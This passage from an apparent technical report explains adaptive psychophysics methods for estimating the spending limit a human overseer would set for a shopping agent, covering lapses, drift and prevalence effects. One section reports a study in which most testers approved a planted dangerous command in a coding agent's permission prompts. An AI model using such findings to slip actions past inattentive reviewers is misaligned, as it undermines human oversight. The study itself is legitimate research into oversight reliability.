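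The difference lies in how the program picks the next question. It looks for the one whose answer should leave the least uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the whole grid. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2008), in *A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics*, set out the calculation. For every price that the program could ask about, it

1. averages over the grid to find the probability of each answer,
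2. works out what the grid would look like after an acceptance and after a rejection, and computes the entropy of both,
3. averages the two entropies, weighting each by the probability of that answer.

The next question is the price with the lowest average.

Suppose the grid has four equally likely cells, which combine a boundary of 64 or 128 dollars with a spread of 0.25 or 1. The entropy is then 2 bits. The next question could be about 91 dollars, which is halfway between the two boundaries on a log scale. An overseer with a 64-dollar boundary would reject it 88% of the time if the spread is narrow and 62% if it is wide. With a 128-dollar boundary, those figures are 12% and 38%. A rejection would change the four probabilities, in the same order, from 25% each to 44%, 31%, 6% and 19%, which lowers the entropy to 1.74 bits. An acceptance would swap the probabilities of the two boundaries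 at each spread and give the same entropy, so the expected entropy after the question is also 1.74 bits.

| Price asked about | Expected entropy afterwards | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $91 | 1.74 bits | 0.26 bits |
| $64 or $128 | 1.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| $32 or $256 | 1.90 bits | 0.10 bits |
| $16 or $512 | 1.95 bits | 0.05 bits |

So the program asks about 91 dollars. Once it has located the boundary at 64 dollars, only the spread remains unknown. An overseer with that boundary rejects a 64-dollar purchase half the time whatever the spread, so asking about 64 dollars again tells the designer nothing about the spread. At 128 dollars, an overseer with a narrow spread rejects 98% of the time and one with a wide spread 73%, so the answer gives 0.11 bits of information on average. The psi method starts near the boundary and later moves some of its questions away from it.

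The program looks only one question ahead. Barthelmé and Mamassian note that minimising the entropy expected at the end of the whole session would be ideal but takes too much computation. Even looking one question ahead used to be demanding, but Lesmes and colleagues' laptop needed only about a tenth of a second per trial for a grid with three unknowns and 120 possible stimuli. That delay is short enough when a person has to read a description of a purchase on each trial.

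### Why the spread costs more than the boundary

The gain of 0.11 bits is small, and this is a general problem with estimating the spread. The Fisher information that a judgment carries about the boundary is P(1 − P)/s². For the spread, measured in proportion to its size, the same derivation gives

I = P(1 − P) · z²,  with z = (x − a)/s

A question at the boundary has z = 0 and adds no information about the spread. A question far from the boundary also adds little, because P(1 − P) is close to zero. The most informative questions are at z = ±2.4, where the overseer gives the less common answer 8% of the time. In the example, these are at prices of 28 and 147 dollars. Each judgment there gives 0.44 units of information, so the relative error in the spread after n judgments is at best about 1.5/√n. Reducing that error to 20% takes 57 judgments, and reducing it to 10% takes 227. By comparison,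 16 judgments were enough to locate the boundary to within a quarter of a doubling.

These questions also provide only about 31% as much information about the boundary as questions placed on it. Leek and colleagues mention Levitt's suggestion to estimate the boundary and the spread together by placing questions one standard deviation above and below the midpoint. In the example, those questions would be at 34 and 120 dollars, and would provide 90% of the best possible information about the spread and 48% of the best possible information about the boundary.

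Many researchers have tried to estimate the slope without extra trials, by fitting a curve to the answers from an ordinary staircase. Leek and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated forced-choice runs per condition. For runs of 50 to 200 trials, the fitted curves were too steep. By their correction formula, a true slope of 1 would be estimated at about 1.45 after 50 two-alternative trials, 1.26 after 100 and 1.13 after 200. The estimates were mostly accurate from 200 trials on, and longer runs improved them little.

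Part of the reason is that a staircase repeats questions selectively. Suppose the true rejection rate at 32 dollars is 12%, and the designer asks about that amount once, then again only if the overseer rejects it. The recorded rate is zero in the 88% of cases where the overseer accepts, and a half in most of the others, where an acceptance follows the rejection. The average recorded rate is about 7%. A staircase does something similar, because an unusual rejection at 32 dollars sends it down to 16, where an acceptance almost always brings it straight back to 32. This dilutes unusual answers and makes the curve look steeper than it is.

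Overestimating the steepness matters if the designer uses the curve to set a cautious limit. If a 50-judgment staircase overstated the steepness of the purchasing curve by 45%, the designer would place the 5% rejection point at 32 dollars instead of 23, but the overseer actually rejects 12% of purchases at 32 dollars.

### Psi-marginal and QUEST+

Most designers care about the boundary and want the spread only because it helps to find the boundary. The psi method gives equal weight to both, so it may ask questions that narrow down the spread but not the spending limit. Psi-marginal, which Nicolaas Prins published in 2013, changes one step. Before computing the entropy, the program adds up the probabilities of all cells that share a boundary, whatever their spread. The entropy then measures only uncertainty about the boundary, and the program picks the question expected to reduce it most.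 In the four-cell example with the boundary already settled, the expected reduction from asking about 128 dollars would be zero. The grid still includes different spreads, so the program does not rely on a single guess about the spread.

The guess rate and the lapse rate, which set the curve's lower and upper asymptotes, are also unknown. The original psi method fixes both in advance. QUEST+, Watson's later extension of QUEST, can include them in the grid and chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about all four parameters together. Psi-marginal can include them too, but the designer can treat any of them as a nuisance parameter and sum the probabilities over its possible values.

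| Method | Boundary | Spread | Guess and lapse rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | estimated | assumed | assumed |
| Psi | estimated | estimated | assumed |
| QUEST+ | estimated | estimated | estimated |
| Psi-marginal | estimated | estimated or averaged out | estimated or averaged out |

The table shows typical uses. Estimating more unknowns doesn't always make a method better, because questions at 1 or 1,024 dollars help estimate the asymptotes but provide almost no information about the boundary. The next section covers how much error a wrong lapse rate causes.

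### Six methods compared

*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large comparison. It simulated a test of depth vision in which an observer says which of two patterns is closer, and gave each method 60, 90 or 120 trials. The methods were constant stimuli, ZEST, psi, psi-marginal and two variants called psi-grid and psi-marg-grid, which repeatedly rescale the grid to the range that still looks plausible. Each method ran 2,000 times for each of 13 thresholds. The adaptive methods all began with the same twelve fixed trials, going from easy to hard, so in a 60-trial run they chose only 48 of the questions.

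For ordinary observers, whose performance rises steadily with the strength of the stimulus, the five adaptive methods had a median bias below 1%. The method of constant stimuli had a bias above 3.5% and much more scattered estimates. With 120 trials, the two best methods, psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid, were 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli and 1.6 times as precise as psi. With 60 trials, they did about as well as psi with 120.

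Constant stimuli had two disadvantages in this comparison. The curve fits assumed a fixed lapse rate, which added some bias. The nine levels also ranged from 1 to 3,000 arcseconds, while Chopin and colleagues say an experimenter would normally concentrate them around the likely threshold. Such a wide range is still realistic for a stranger's spending limit, which might be 5 dollars or 500. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* reports a smaller advantage for adaptive selection. In its simulations, choosing questions by information took 50 to 60 trials to reach the accuracy that uniform selection reached in 100.

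Chopin and colleagues found that psi-marginal did better than ZEST, while Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues found the reverse. Chopin and colleagues gave ZEST a fixed spread of 2, although their simulated observers had spreads from 0.2 to 2. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues had tuned the assumed spread to measurements of real people. ZEST seems to do better than psi-marginal when its fixed spread is well informed, which it would not be for acceptability judgments.

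The simulations also included observers whose performance rises and then falls. This happens in depth vision because people stop seeing depth when the two eyes' images differ too much. When the methods assumed a curve that only rises, all six had median biases above 4,000%, and extra trials hardly helped. Errors this large are possible because the scale covers such a wide range. For example, estimating a threshold of 20 arcseconds as 1,300 is an error of 6,400%. Allowing for the fall in performance brought every median bias below 5%.

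Purchases could easily produce such a curve. An overseer might reject a 2-dollar phone charger as a likely fake, accept one for 20 dollars and reject one for 200. A staircase that starts at 2 dollars would drop to 1 dollar after the first rejection and stay at the bottom of the scale. The designer would conclude that the overseer wants no chargers. Chopin and colleagues recommend that experimenters allow for a fall whenever they are unsure, since with psi-marginal or psi-marg-grid this did no harm at 120 trials and little at 60. Asking about a few scattered prices at the start would also expose the problem.

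Finally, they simulated people who answer at random and counted how often each method wrongly classed them as having measurable depth vision. With the rising curve, this happened in at most 1.1% of runs. With the more flexible curve, it happened in 56% to 63% of runs for constant stimuli and in roughly 21% to 34% for psi and psi-grid. For ZEST, psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid, the rate was about 4% at 60 trials and 0.15% at 120.

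These low rates do not carry over to value judgments. In a forced-choice task, random answers are right half the time at every level, so they look like the answers of somebody who can't see the stimulus. In a yes-or-no task, random answers reject half the purchases, which is also what an overseer does at the boundary. If the overseer tosses a coin for every purchase, QUEST with an assumed spread of 0.5 settles on a price determined by the first few tosses, and after 16 tosses it reports a standard error of about a quarter of a doubling. The designer would have to ask about some obvious cases to discover that the answers were random.

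### Yes-or-no answers from real people

Most of the trial counts above come from forced choice, so they are probably too high for acceptability judgments. McKee and colleagues calculated that forced choice needs four times as many trials as yes-or-no judgments, so the 60 to 120 trials of Chopin and colleagues would correspond to 15 to 30 yes-or-no judgments.

Lesmes and colleagues tested their yes-or-no method, a relative of psi, on simulated observers and on people. The task was to say whether a faint striped patch was present. In the simulations, the estimates after 25 trials had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.15 log units, which is a third to a half of a doubling in contrast. Four people then did the task, and each also completed 50 trials at each of eight fixed contrast levels as a reference. By trial 25, their estimates varied by about a third of a doubling, consistent with the simulations.

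After that, people did less well than the simulated observers. The scatter grew between trial 50 and trial 100 when it should have shrunk, and a gap of about 0.15 doublings from the reference remained. The reference has its own errors, so the method may not have caused the gap. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since there were only four participants and one was an author. It agrees with what Karmali and colleagues found.

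A variant with a third answer, "not sure", did better than plain yes-or-no. Its estimates scattered by a third of a doubling after 15 trials and by a sixth after 50. This would be easy to try with purchases, and an agent could also use the "not sure" answers to identify which purchases it should ask about.

In one condition of the same study, Lesmes and colleagues cued people before each trial to be either lax or strict, and rewarded them with points for doing so. One participant said yes half the time at a contrast of about 10% under the lax cue and 20% under the strict one. The researchers designed their method to remove this effect because they wanted to know what people could see. A method for finding a spending limit has to keep the person's criterion in the measurement, so the wording of the instructions could shift the boundary by more than the random error left after 25 well-chosen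 questions.

### Learning to choose questions

In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written selection rule with a neural network. They trained it on simulated observers whose true parameters they knew, rewarding it after each answer if its estimate had put more probability on the true values. Unlike psi and QUEST+, the network learned to plan over a whole session. The designer can also specify which parameters matter.

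In simulated sessions of 30 questions, the ALINE network estimated threshold and slope about as accurately as QUEST+ and psi-marginal. For the guess and lapse rates, ALINE and psi-marginal clearly beat QUEST+, which spent too many questions on the threshold and slope. When Huang and colleagues set ALINE to estimate threshold and slope, it concentrated its questions near the threshold. When they set it to estimate the guess and lapse rates, it moved to the extremes of the scale, where a mistake probably comes from a guess or lapse rather than a difficult judgment. These choices, which ALINE learned through training, roughly match those an entropy calculation would produce.

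Planning ahead therefore brought no visible gain on the quantity that matters most for a spending limit. The network's clear advantage is speed. It picks a question in 0.002 seconds, compared with 0.02 for psi-marginal and 0.07 for QUEST+, but an overseer who needs several seconds to read about a purchase would not notice the difference. Speed becomes valuable when a case has many features besides its price, because a grid covering all of them soon becomes too large to search between questions. However, the network has to be retrained when the prior changes, and it may do badly with people who behave unlike the simulated observers.

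## What do careless answers do to the estimate?

The methods above treat every answer as a judgment of the purchase shown. But overseers sometimes lapse by tapping the wrong button, looking away, or agreeing just to clear the screen. As before, figures without a named source are calculations for the purchasing example.

### One slip early in a run

The staircase in the previous section started at 16 dollars with steps of two doublings and switched to single doublings after the first reversal. Suppose the overseer means to accept the first purchase but taps "not acceptable". The staircase drops to 4 dollars. The overseer accepts that, which counts as a reversal, so the steps shrink and the staircase climbs through 8, 16 and 32 dollars. It reaches 64 dollars on the sixth judgment instead of the second. If the later answers follow the same pattern as before, the estimate is still about right,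 but ten judgments give two usable reversals instead of four.

Smaller steps make this worse. If the steps shrink to half a doubling, the staircase doesn't get back to 64 dollars until the tenth judgment, and it produces no usable reversals. A designer who instead averaged the prices since the slip would put the boundary at 16 dollars.

In QUEST, a careless answer stays in the calculation for the whole run. In the earlier example, the overseer accepted a 32-dollar purchase and rejected a 203-dollar one. Suppose the overseer instead accepts the 203-dollar purchase by accident and then answers as intended.

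| Judgment | Price | Answer | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32 | accept | $203 |
| 2 | $203 | accept (slip) | $490 |
| 3 | $490 | reject | $311 |
| 4 | $311 | reject | $216 |
| 5 | $216 | reject | $164 |
| 6 | $164 | reject | $127 |
| 7 | $127 | reject | $103 |

Without the slip, the estimate would have been 80 dollars after two judgments. With it, five correct rejections in a row bring the estimate down only to 103 dollars.

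The estimate recovers slowly because this version of QUEST assumes that lapses never happen. If the boundary were 64 dollars, an attentive overseer would accept a 203-dollar purchase only 3% of the time, so when the overseer accepts one, the program cuts the probability of a 64-dollar boundary from 16% to 1%. If the program allows for 5% of answers being wrong at any price, the same two opening answers distort the estimate less, and three rejections are enough to bring it down to about 100 dollars.

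The difference between assuming no lapses and allowing for them grows with distance from the boundary. An accidental acceptance at 512 dollars favours a 512-dollar boundary over a 64-dollar one by 200 to 1 if the program assumes no lapses, and by about 10 to 1 if it allows for a 5% lapse rate. With that allowance, no single answer can shift the odds between two boundaries by more than a factor of 19. Without it there is no limit, so slips on the most obvious cases do the most damage.

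### Fixing the lapse rate at zero

Wichmann and Hill (2001) showed that the same thing happens when researchers fit a curve after the experiment. In their example, an observer does six blocks of 50 trials in a forced-choice detection task. On the last trial, with the strongest stimulus, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve must rise to 100% correct, this one answer in 300 cuts its slope from 1.05 to 0.56 and, by their fitted parameters, raises the threshold by about half. If the lapse rate can vary between 0 and 6% in the fit, the slope hardly changes.

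They then ran simulations with 120 to 960 trials, seven ways of spacing the test levels, and true lapse rates of up to 5%. Fixing the lapse rate at zero made slopes up to 30% too shallow and shifted thresholds by up to 8% of the stimulus range. More trials reduced the random error but not the bias, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95% confidence interval.

The bias was worst when the test levels included very easy ones. The eleven-price design is vulnerable to this because most of its prices are obvious cases. In a yes-or-no task, mistaken yeses and mistaken noes tend to cancel out in the estimate of the boundary, but both make the curve look shallower. If the designer underestimated the slope by 30%, the price that the overseer seems to reject 5% of the time would be 15 dollars instead of 23.

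### The cost when the lapse rate is known

Even a designer who models lapses perfectly needs more judgments. Suppose that a share λ of answers to obvious cases come out wrong, equally often in both directions. An overseer who stops paying attention on 10% of judgments and tosses a mental coin has a λ of 0.05, because half of the coin tosses happen to give the intended answer. The observed rejection rate is then

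P(observed) = λ + (1 − 2λ) · P

where P is the rejection rate of an attentive overseer. When the boundary moves, the observed rate changes by only 1 − 2λ times as much as P does. At the boundary both rates are 50%, so the random variation in the answers is the same as before. Fisher information grows with the square of the rate of change, so each judgment at the boundary is worth

I = (1 − 2λ)² / (4s²)

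The number of judgments needed for a given precision therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2λ)².

| λ | Share of coin-toss answers | Judgments needed, relative to no lapses | For a standard error of 0.25 doublings | For 0.1 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 1.23 | 20 | 123 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 1.56 | 25 | 156 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 2.8 | 44 | 278 |

The loss from ordinary carelessness is this modest only for questions at the boundary. At 256 dollars, a λ of 0.05 removes more than three-quarters of the little information a judgment provides, since an acceptance could easily be a slip. Carelessness also makes the spread harder to estimate, because the best questions for estimating it are away from the boundary. Measuring the spread to within 20% takes about 93 judgments instead of 57.

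The calculation also assumes that lapses are equally common in both directions. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* uses a more general model, in which an observer who lapses draws an answer from a fixed distribution that may favour one answer. An impatient overseer, for example, might automatically approve 20% of purchases and judge the rest attentively. This overseer would reject half the purchases at 76 dollars instead of 64. With 40% automatic approvals, that point moves to 112 dollars. A designer who assumes that this overseer's lapses are even will get the wrong boundary however many questions they ask.

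### Evidence from children

Researchers who test children have studied lapses closely, because children's attention wanders. In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) tested 31 children aged 6 to 7, 39 aged 7 to 9, and 19 adults. Participants played a space-themed game in which they said which of two sets of moving dots was faster. Each did the task with QUEST, with a staircase and with fixed test levels. Every version included 16 catch trials, where the answer was obvious because one set of dots moved more than five times as fast as the other.

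About half of the participants made no mistakes on the catch trials. The youngest children made the most and the adults the fewest. After allowing for age, participants who made any mistakes had higher thresholds, averaging 1.37 degrees per second compared with 0.97 for the others. This doesn't prove that lapses raised the thresholds, since a child who finds the task hard may both make mistakes on the catch trials and have a higher threshold.

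To isolate the effect of lapses, Manning and colleagues simulated a child with a true threshold of 0.97 and made a growing share of the answers random. They compared each method's own estimate with a curve fitted afterwards to the same answers. QUEST's estimate was 0.19 degrees per second above the fitted one with no lapses and 2.57 above it when 40% of answers were random. For the average of the staircase reversals, the gap grew from 0.06 to 0.56. The fitted thresholds were much less affected, rising by only 0.18 to 0.26 as random answers went from zero to 25% of the total. That rise is about a quarter of the difference between the youngest children and the adults, so inattention probably doesn't explain most of that difference.

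Lapse rates differ widely between groups. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, cite an earlier study of theirs in which 350 schoolchildren got 19% of easy catch trials wrong. Trained adults rarely reach 5%. An overseer with a λ of 0.19 would need 2.6 times as many judgments as one who never lapsed. The lapse rate of a paid rater working through a long list of purchases is presumably between those of the two groups, but nobody seems to have measured it.

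Lapses always raise the threshold in a forced-choice task, because a random answer can only make people look less sensitive than they are, but in a yes-or-no task such as approving purchases they can move it either way. A one-up one-down staircase still settles at 64 dollars if mistaken acceptances and mistaken refusals are equally likely. The same slips do shift the result under more cautious rules. With four acceptances required before each increase and a λ of 0.1, the staircase settles at 27 dollars instead of 36. If the target is the price the overseer accepts 95% of the time, the staircase sinks towards the bottom of the scale, because an overseer who slips on 10% of obvious cases never accepts anything 95% of the time.

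### Remedies and what they cost

Fitting a curve to all the answers at the end of a run needs no extra judgments. In Manning and colleagues' simulations, it reduced the bias even when the fit assumed no lapses, so it seems worth doing.

A designer can also guard against early slips. Jones (2018) mentions restarting a children's test if the child makes a mistake in the first three trials. An overseer's answers can't be marked right or wrong in the same way, but the designer could begin by asking about purchases of $1 and $1,024 and start again if either answer is bizarre. This check takes two judgments.

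More catch trials spread through the session would show whether the overseer keeps paying attention. They readily expose someone who answers at random, since a coin-tosser has only a 3% chance of getting five in a row right, but they are poor at measuring an ordinary lapse rate. An overseer with a λ of 0.05 has a 44% chance of making no mistakes on 16 catch trials, and a perfect score on 16 is still compatible with a λ as high as 0.17. Estimating a rate of 5% to within two percentage points would take about 120 catch trials, several times as many trials as the search for the boundary itself. Catch trials also have to cover both ends of the scale, because an overseer who approves everything will pass every test at 1 dollar. The designer also has to be right about which answers are obvious, because someone who rejects a 1-dollar charger may be worried that it will catch fire, which is not a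 lapse.

Wichmann and Hill's remedy was to estimate the lapse rate within narrow limits as part of the fit, which they found essentially unbiased from about 480 trials. Nicolaas Prins, who developed psi-marginal, could not reproduce that result. His paper *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* reports systematic bias in both threshold and slope even with a free lapse rate, especially when an adaptive method had chosen the questions. An adaptive method asks few easy questions, and according to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, data without such questions contain almost no information about lapses. Estimating the lapse rate therefore requires some judgments at prices where the answer is obvious.

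The simpler alternative is to assume a small lapse rate, such as 2%. Wichmann and Hill found that this removes the bias only if the true rate is within about one percentage point of the assumed one. One of them, who regularly fitted curves to a single observer's data, got lapse rates anywhere from 0 to 5%. In an adaptive run on purchases, a rough value still prevents a single slip from dominating the estimate, and assuming one requires no extra judgments.

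Psi-marginal can average over possible lapse rates, and it automatically sets how many obvious cases to include. Prins points out that a method that tries to measure the lapse rate for its own sake wastes many trials on it, while psi-marginal includes an obvious case only when doing so is the best way to narrow down the threshold or slope. This is probably the best option for a designer with 30 or 40 judgments. It doesn't help if attention comes and goes in long stretches, because the model assumes a constant lapse rate.

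In *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments*, Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018) used an algorithm that, after the session, finds and removes data from periods of inattention. They cite earlier work in which it reduced estimation errors by up to about 75%. Their runs lasted up to 120 trials, though, and a designer with only 25 judgments could not discard many of them.

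### Lapses that may not be careless

All these remedies treat lapses as noise. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, found evidence against this in rats. The rats judged whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second, and got water for correct answers. Over 347,537 trials, 17 rats lapsed 21% of the time with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and 6% with both. If lapses were just occasional random errors, the rats would have lapsed equally often in all three conditions.

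The researchers tested whether rats lapsed less when they got both sounds and lights because they paid more attention. They added more sound-and-light trials, but with the lights always flashing 12 times per second, too close to the dividing line to help much. These trials were just as eye-catching as the other sound-and-light trials, and a rat had to pay attention to tell them apart, yet the rats lapsed more on them. A model in which uncertain rats sometimes try the less promising option, to learn how much reward it gives, fitted the data better than a model of inattention. When the researchers changed the reward for one response, only the lapses towards that response changed.

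An overseer might explore too. Someone with a new shopping agent could approve an odd 200-dollar purchase to see what arrives, or refuse a cheap one to check that the agent stops. These answers show something about how far the person trusts the agent, which a designer would miss by discarding them as noise. The (1 − 2λ)² formula would also fail, since it assumes the same lapse rate at every price. Exploration is less of a worry in a survey of hypothetical purchases, where the overseer has nothing to gain by experimenting. The finding also comes from rats working for water, which is very different from people judging purchases, so it is a reason for caution about the standard view rather than a replacement for it.

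### People approving an AI agent's commands

The most direct evidence about inattentive overseers comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), an article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs commands. The article promotes a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automated check, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that human review works badly.

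The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. With this many testers, the sampling error is only about one percentage point. Testers rejected the command about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

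The dangerous command served as a single catch trial, and 86% of the testers failed it. Some of the 910 who approved may have read the command without seeing the danger, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment. People might be more careful with their own files. But the company's figures from real use also suggest that people approve these requests out of habit, since users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

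The 97% is weak evidence by itself, because most of the requests were probably harmless. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, since it shows that the same kind of user is willing to say no. But the comparison is imperfect, because people may reject a plan as poor engineering without finding it unacceptable.

The drop from 17% to 5% resembles a well-known pattern. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace it to Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people watching for brief signals missed more of them over time. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out that a falling detection rate can reflect either lower sensitivity or a changed criterion for reporting a signal. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021) fitted whole psychometric curves to responses from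 the first and last four minutes of an online experiment. They found decisive evidence that lapses increased, strong evidence that people became more reluctant to report a signal, and only weak evidence that they became less sensitive.

A change of criterion would mean that the value boundary itself had moved, while lapses would lower the top of the curve without moving the boundary. One dangerous command per tester isn't enough to fully distinguish the two. Lapses are the more likely explanation, because a modest change of criterion would hardly affect the verdict on an obviously dangerous command. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, since five out of six testers missed the command even early on.

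If the overseer of the shopping agent behaved like these testers, they would read 13.6% of requests and approve the rest automatically. The true boundary would still be 64 dollars, but the answers would look like this.

| Price | Rejections if attentive | Rejections with 86.4% automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 2% | 0.2% |
| $64 | 50% | 7% |
| $256 | 98% | 13% |
| $1,024 | 100% | 14% |

The second curve never reaches 50%, so it has no acceptability boundary. A one-up one-down staircase would climb to 1,024 dollars and stay near there for most of the session. QUEST without an allowance for lapses would also move towards the top of the scale. Either way, the designer would conclude that this overseer has almost no spending limit, even though the approvals mainly reflect how rarely the overseer reads the requests.

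The 13.6% is also an average over people who each saw one dangerous command, so it could mean that about a seventh of the testers read everything and the others read nothing, or that everyone read about a seventh of the requests. In the first case, a designer could use catch trials to find the careful readers and measure their boundaries normally, though they may also have stricter limits than other people.

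In the second case, the designer could still work out the boundary from the shape of the low curve, but only if they knew exactly how often the overseer approves without reading. Even then, reaching a standard error of a quarter of a doubling would take about 190 judgments instead of 16. It would take about 150 at the rejection rate the testers showed early in a session, and about 530 at their rate after 50 requests.

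## What happens when the boundary moves during the session?

So far the overseer's boundary has stayed at 64 dollars from the first question to the last. A real overseer might grow stricter as the purchases go by, or get used to large sums and stop objecting to them. Psychophysicists call this nonstationarity, or drift. As before, figures without a named source are calculations for the purchasing example.

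### Simulated drift

In *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg (2015) simulated a person reporting whether they felt a small electrical pulse. The threshold began at 0.3 milliamps and either stayed there, rose by a steady 0.1 milliamps per minute, or rose quickly and levelled off. The spread stayed at 0.05 milliamps throughout. The researchers simulated each condition 10,000 times, with about 240 answers per run.

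An ordinary curve fit, which ignores the order of the answers, came close to the average threshold in every condition, but its slope was too shallow whenever the threshold moved. A person whose threshold climbs past 0.8 milliamps feels a pulse of that strength early in the session and misses it later. The fit pools those answers, so the shift looks like hesitation. Similarly, an overseer whose limit drops from 128 to 32 dollars during the session could look undecided about the amounts in between.

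Doll and colleagues tried two corrections. The first added time to the formula, which lets the threshold rise or fall in a straight line. This fixed the slope when the drift was steady, but not when the threshold levelled off. The second refitted the curve in a moving window of 25 answers and averaged the results. This gave good slopes for every kind of drift, but the estimate for any one moment was less precise than with the straight-line version.

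They also applied the corrections to two people whose thresholds had visibly moved during a ten-minute test. For one, the ordinary fit gave a single threshold of 0.56 milliamps, while the straight-line fit put it at 0.09 at the start and 0.95 at the end. The moving window gave a curve nearly ten times as steep as the ordinary fit's. The other person's threshold rose for five minutes, fell for three and rose again, so a straight line could not describe it.

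In these simulations, the threshold drifted by up to 20 times the spread. On the purchasing curve, that would be ten doublings, the whole range from 1 to 1,024 dollars. If the overseer's limit slid from 64 to 32 dollars, the fitted spread would be only about 5% too wide. The bigger problem with drift of that size is that the average boundary over the session is no longer the current one. Doll and colleagues warn that their methods may give different thresholds when there are fewer than 50 answers, and a designer looking for a spending limit will often have fewer than that.

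### Why more judgments can make the estimate worse

Suppose the boundary moves in one direction by δ doublings per judgment, and the designer wants to know where it is at the end of the session. The designer averages over the last n judgments, all of them close to the boundary. The random error has a variance of 4s²/n, as before. But those answers describe the boundary as it was, on average, n/2 judgments ago, so the estimate also lags behind by δn/2. Together,

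squared error ≈ 4s²/n + (δn/2)²

More judgments shrink the random part and increase the lag. The total is smallest where its derivative, −4s²/n² + δ²n/2, is zero. That gives n³ = 8s²/δ², or

n = 2(s/δ)^(2/3)

If the spread is 0.5 and the boundary drifts by 0.01 doublings per judgment, or one doubling over 100 judgments, the best number of judgments is about 27.

| Judgments averaged | Random error (doublings) | Lag (doublings) | Typical total error (doublings) |
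|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 27 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Averaging 100 judgments gives a larger error here than averaging ten. The best number is 27, but 16 judgments do almost as well. No number of judgments gets the error below 0.24 doublings, and this minimum shrinks only with the cube root of the drift, so halving it requires a drift eight times slower. A typical error of 0.05 doublings, the finest precision in the best-case table, would require a boundary that moves by no more than one doubling in about 10,000 judgments, which seems unlikely for anyone's spending limit.

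QUEST gives old and new answers equal weight. After 100 answers, its standard error would be a tenth of a doubling, but its estimate would lag half a doubling behind the boundary. The designer can make older answers count less by widening the probability distribution slightly after each answer. A staircase with fixed steps keeps following the boundary without this change, as long as the designer averages only the later reversals.

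The straight-line correction removes the lag if the drift is steady. But a fitted line is less certain at its end than in its middle, and its variance there is four times that of a simple average. With the same spread and drift, the line would need about 72 judgments to be more accurate than an average of the last 27, so in a short session it is better to ignore old answers.

All this assumes that the designer wants the latest boundary. If the questions caused the drift, the boundary at the start is probably closer to what the overseer thinks in ordinary life, and by the same arithmetic the designer would do best to estimate it from roughly the first 27 judgments. The designer therefore needs to know why the boundary moved before choosing which judgments to use.

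### When unacceptable cases become rare

One well-documented cause of a moving boundary is a change in the mix of cases. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots each, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group the share stayed at half, and for the other it fell in steps to 6% by the 351st dot. By the last 200 dots, students in the second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group answered the same way at the end as at the beginning, so repetition alone did not move their boundary.

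The last study in the paper is much closer to the overseer's task. In it, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which online raters had already scored for acceptability. In one borderline proposal, researchers would give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. At first, a third of the proposals were ones the raters had considered unethical. After 96 proposals, that share began to fall for one group, eventually to about 4%. This group rejected more of the borderline proposals in the last 48 judgments than in the first 48, but students who saw a constant mix did not.

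An overseer who behaved like these students would set a lower spending limit as expensive purchases became rare. It is hard to say how much lower, because Levari and colleagues point out that ethicality can at best be ranked, so a designer can't measure the shift and convert it into doublings. The students' sessions were also many times longer than a 25-question search.

The researchers tried several ways to stop the effect, using the dots:

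- They told people beforehand that blue dots would become less common.
- They told people to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again.
- They added a 10-dollar bonus for the five most consistent participants.
- They cut the share of blue dots abruptly, which might have made the change easier to notice.

None of these removed the effect. Measured by the coefficient in their statistical model, the effect was about a quarter larger with the instruction alone and 30% smaller with the instruction and the bonus. Most participants could not win the bonus, which made it a weak incentive, so larger payments might reduce the effect more. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, people called fewer dots blue.

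### Feedback reverses the shift

Airport screeners and radiologists tend to make the opposite error, missing more weapons or tumours when these are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained the difference. The 51 participants with usable data judged dots with and without being told after each answer whether it was correct. In both conditions the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 dots. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as before, but fewer with it.

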